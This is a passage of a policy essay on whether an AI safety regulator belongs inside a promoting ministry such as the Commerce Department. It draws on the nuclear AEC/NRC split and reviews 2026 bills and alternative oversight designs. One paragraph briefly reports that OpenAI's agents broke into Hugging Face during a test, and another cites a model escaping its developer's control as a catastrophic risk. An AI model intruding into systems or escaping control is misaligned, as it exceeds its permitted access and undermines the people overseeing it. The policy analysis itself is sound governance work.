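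AISI's record does support the narrower claim that a government can house competent testers beside the officials who promote AI and still let them publish bad news, at least when its leaders want to hear it. The American centre lost its right to publish under a similar arrangement, so the arrangement alone can't explain either result.

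## How far the nuclear precedent fits AI, and the designs proposed

AI bodies have short records, so people who argue about where to put an AI regulator often borrow from older industries, especially nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most are about arms races, treaties and international institutions. Newer ones deal with domestic safety regulation, and several of these propose a single outside body with a clear mandate. Some treat the NRC as a possible blueprint. But Hatz does not discuss the split of the AEC that produced the NRC, and most of the works predate Trump's order of May 2025, which showed how exposed the NRC was to presidential intervention.

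Hatz defends such comparisons even where the two technologies differ, because a failed policy can still serve as a warning. She also repeats a caution from Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work she reviewed, that a single historical case is a sample of one.

### Comparing AI with nuclear power

The AEC was unusually involved in the industry it regulated. It owned the fuel at first, paid for much of the research, persuaded utilities to build reactors and then decided whether to license them. AI companies mostly raise their own money and build their own models, so an official who finds a model unsafe is not usually criticising her own department's work. This makes the conflict of interest weaker than the AEC's, although it grows when a government buys shares in a developer or takes a percentage of chip sales.

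The same difference makes the 1974 remedy harder to copy. The AEC could refuse a licence, and Congress moved that power to the NRC along with nearly 2,000 staff. Most governments have no AI licence to refuse, and Trump's order of June 2026 did not create one (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). If Congress only moved CAISI out of the Commerce Department, CAISI would still be a small testing office with no licence to refuse. It would also no longer share a department with the export control bureau, whose letter gave Anthropic its main reason to satisfy CAISI's testers.

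Nuclear harm was in some ways easier to identify. The people most at risk live near the reactor, and an inspector can measure the radiation at the fence. But the argument in 1972 was about the chance of a meltdown, and the AEC's own experts could not agree on whether emergency cooling would work. AI regulators have a harder job because people disagree even about which harms to expect, and the product changes while officials study it. The NRC's 18-month review of TerraPower's reactor was considered fast, whereas OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 in June 2026 to GPT-6.2 before the end of the year. An AI regulator would have to rely on judgement more often, with little data to show afterwards whether it had been too strict or too lax. Any bias among its officials could therefore affect more decisions, so the department they work in probably matters more for AI than for reactors.

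Rivalry with other states is the closest parallel between nuclear power and AI. American officials in the 1950s wanted reactors partly because they feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would get ahead. In May 2026 Trump pulled an earlier draft of his AI order because, Lennett reports, he did not want a regulatory "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China. Promotion was a security aim in both periods, and a president can keep that aim however the agencies are reorganised.

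Dividing military from civilian work is more complicated for AI, because the same model can serve a bank and an army. Bomb factories and power stations were different buildings, so in 1974 Congress could leave the bombs with the development agency and give the power stations to the regulator. Under the June order, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which AI models are advanced enough for the government's voluntary reviews. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump directed military and intelligence agencies in the same month to adopt AI faster. The NSA therefore judges the dangers of models that it is also under orders to use. So far this has not made it lenient, since it was pressing for controls on Anthropic's models before Fable 5 came out.

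The nuclear lesson that best fits AI may be about who controls safety research. The AEC officials who developed reactors also decided which safety experiments to fund, and they gave inconvenient ones a low priority. AI companies now run most of the safety tests on their own models. A regulator in any department would avoid the AEC's mistake if it could choose and run its own tests, but even a separate agency would repeat the mistake if it relied on the companies' tests.

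### A regulator inside the Commerce Department

Most of the main American proposals of 2026 would leave the regulator in the Commerce Department, beside the officials who help sell American AI abroad. The first was a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June as the Great American AI Act. It would write CAISI into law and give it $300 million over three years, about ten times its regular budget, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The commerce secretary would appoint its director (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). Large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

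In July Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* reports that supporters mainly wanted to set uniform national standards and spare small companies red tape. A practical argument for Commerce was that CAISI already worked with the leading developers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a favourable review, highlights an emergency power that would let the commerce secretary suspend a model posing an imminent catastrophic risk.

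A new under secretary for AI security would do the day-to-day work, including writing the rules and licensing the auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill provides for this office only in a single line of its definitions, which has the commerce secretary appoint the under secretary. The Senate would not vote on the appointment. In 1974, by contrast, senators insisted on voting again even on AEC commissioners who were moving to the new nuclear regulator.

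Industry critics thought the June draft went too far. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that another federal blueprint is too weak. Under that blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Such a rule would depend on CAISI having enough staff, so Congress could weaken it by cutting CAISI's budget.

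By December the proposals were much stronger. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a draft. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte has not yet signed on to the revision. Democrat Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any release of an advanced model, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to check the models.

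SAFE would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The commerce secretary could block a release. CAISI could also set limits on how fast a company's models improve and require a minimum of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months.

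In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself" and Maloy argues that companies should show they have done their homework. Neither explains why Commerce should hold these powers. Under SAFE, Commerce, whose main job is growth, could slow the industry it is supposed to build up. A defender could answer that Commerce will at least consider the downsides of slowing the industry, and that it has already taken a leading American model off the market.

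The strongest objection to putting the regulator in Commerce comes from the department's handling of chip exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. The New York Times reported that Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents and the case later went to the Justice Department. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and in November it put Megaspeed on its export blacklist. Nobody has shown that promotion or money changed the outcome, but an AI regulator under the same secretary would face some of these suspicions from the start.

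Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would add review by a judge. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could halt a model only if it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. These limits probably appeal to Anthropic because it had to shut down two models in one evening.

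Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would protect companies against a hasty or vindictive order, and presidents cannot fire judges. But the judge could not act until Commerce asked, and nobody else in the government could step in if Commerce preferred not to upset a developer. The draft would therefore guard against over-caution but worsen the risk from a dual mandate.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Eleven bills from Obernolte and Trahan's original package had cleared committee by September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, but they will have too few seats to override a presidential veto on their own.

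### Designs outside the Commerce Department

In July 2026 the journalists Eastland and Cook reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet AI models. It would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision and is funded by their fees. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, which was supposed to give banks more protection from AI-enabled hacking and AI developers more predictable rules. Both industries would help set the standards.

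Anthropic and OpenAI had complained that the government's interventions that summer were excessive. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body with a board of independent technical experts, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman praised it. Nuclear executives had likewise supported the 1974 split.

The SEC is not charged with promoting the AI industry, but the law requires it to consider whether its rules help companies raise capital. It would also review the public share offerings that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering. The SEC's exact role remained unclear. Gadinis describes the Treasury's version as reporting to a Treasury official, who would work for the president.

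Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would not create a new agency. He argues that developers already publish safety plans and let outsiders test some of their models, but lack a written standard and independent auditors to check that they follow it. His model is accounting. In 1973 the profession set up an international committee to write its rules, and for 25 years members of the profession ran it. After the SEC refused to recognise the rules unless the committee changed, a full-time board replaced it in 2001. Board members gave up their jobs at accounting firms and drew their salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto new members. More than 140 jurisdictions require the board's standards.

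The White House has taken a step in this direction. Hashim and colleagues report that it gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

Gadinis's design is attractive mainly because a president cannot fire the people who write the standard. But the history he tells also shows how much the board depended on a government agency. The accountants reformed their rule-making body because the SEC could refuse to accept its rules, and no American agency can yet refuse an AI company's safety plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that a market in independent AI auditing does not exist yet. Government would therefore have to do the checking at first, and later approve the auditors and keep its power to act.

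Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan is the clearest proposal for a separate federal agency. Every AI company would need a public charter, renewable every ten years. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve the rest, oversee compliance and manage government testing (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). Jayapal modelled the plan on the licensing of national banks and thinks AI companies should need public permission to operate. The obvious objection is that the companies that matter most for safety would have to win a vote in Congress, where lobbying or unpopularity might count for more than test results. The plan also does not define "AI company".

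Congress could also regulate AI safety through an existing department that does not promote AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after an incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu says Congress could pass it quickly. The bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the attack began in a test of an unreleased model.

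### Dependence on the industry

| Design | Where promotion sits | Who appoints the head | Who pays | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator in Commerce | In the same department | The commerce secretary, in the June draft and the July FRONTIER Act | Congress, though developers hire the auditors | The secretary and the president |
| Body under the SEC | In other departments | Undecided | Undecided, but developers in Hassabis's plan | The SEC, or a Treasury official |
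| Private standards and audits | In government, while the board is outside it | In accounting, the trustees of the foundation behind the board | Developers, most likely | No official, unless a law says so |
| Charter authority | In other departments | Presumably the president | Charter fees | Presumably the president; Congress decides on the largest companies |
| Homeland Security | In other departments | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress | The president |

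The designs furthest from a promotional ministry tend to rely most on the industry's money. FINRA can rely on fees because it has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can threaten its budget. The Institute for Security and Technology counts about five frontier developers. An AI body funded equally by five companies would lose a fifth of its income if one left, which might make it reluctant to fail a company's new model. Unlike voluntary contributions, a compulsory fee set by law would remove most of this danger, and Jayapal's charter fees could work that way.

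Auditors are even more exposed, because the companies they audit pay them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company, while earning about as much from selling it other services as from auditing it. Those fees gave Andersen a conflict of interest even though it had no duty to promote the energy industry. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors. The July FRONTIER Act calls for rules on auditors' conflicts of interest, which would help, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed auditor. A regulator could instead assign auditors to developers and pay the auditors from a common fund.

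With so few developers, the government could also test the models itself. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this might be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from nothing. Some of the works that Hatz reviewed propose that private auditors check a company's management and security while a public body runs the most important safety tests. Government testers would still depend on the companies for access, as AISI does, unless they had a legal right to it. Many of them would also hope to work for a developer one day.

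### Remedies that keep one ministry

A government that keeps AI promotion and safety testing in one ministry can still make it harder for promotion to interfere with safety. For example, it can have the testers report directly to the head of the ministry. This would stop a manager responsible for promotion from softening or delaying a warning, as could have happened at the AEC before it separated its regulators in 1961. It would have done little for CAISI, because CAISI was already in a different part of the Commerce Department from the export promoters, and the people who removed its director ranked above both.

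A duty to publish test results is aimed at the failure CAISI did suffer. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares the centre with the federal agency that crashes cars into walls and shares the results with the public. An AI tester can't always do the same, because a description of a jailbreak also shows readers how to perform one. But the law could set a deadline for publication, say 90 days, which is about how long security researchers commonly give a company to fix a flaw before they disclose it. If a result were still too dangerous to release, the testers could disclose that they had withheld it. A minister could then no longer hide a bad result about a favoured company, or publicise only those about its rivals. The duty would not stop officials from choosing easier tests.

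A law that ranked safety first would deal with goal ambiguity. An inspector who delayed a model would know that the ministry's investment targets were no reason to hurry, and a company could not complain in court that she had given growth too little weight. The gain may be small, since uncertainty about priorities explained little of the penalty that Carrigan found for mixing tasks, and putting safety first in the FAA's duties did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. The wording also matters, because officials who took "safety first" literally could refuse everything. A better law would set a limit on acceptable risk and let growth influence only decisions below it, such as which application to review first.

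Finally, a minister who overrules the testers could have to publish written reasons within a set time. Similarly, if the top official in a British government department thinks a minister's spending plan is poor value for money, the official can ask for a written order, which the department normally publishes. For AI, this would prevent the quiet overruling that scientists at the Minerals Management Service complained about. It would also apply to a minister who was stricter than the testers, so Lutnick would have had to explain why he stopped Fable 5 if CAISI had advised against stopping it. The requirement fails if ministers make their wishes known before the testers write anything down, and officials who expect to be overruled may soften their advice. A law could extend the rule to dismissals. This would not have saved Collin Burns's job at CAISI, but the White House would have had to say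 why he lost it after four days.
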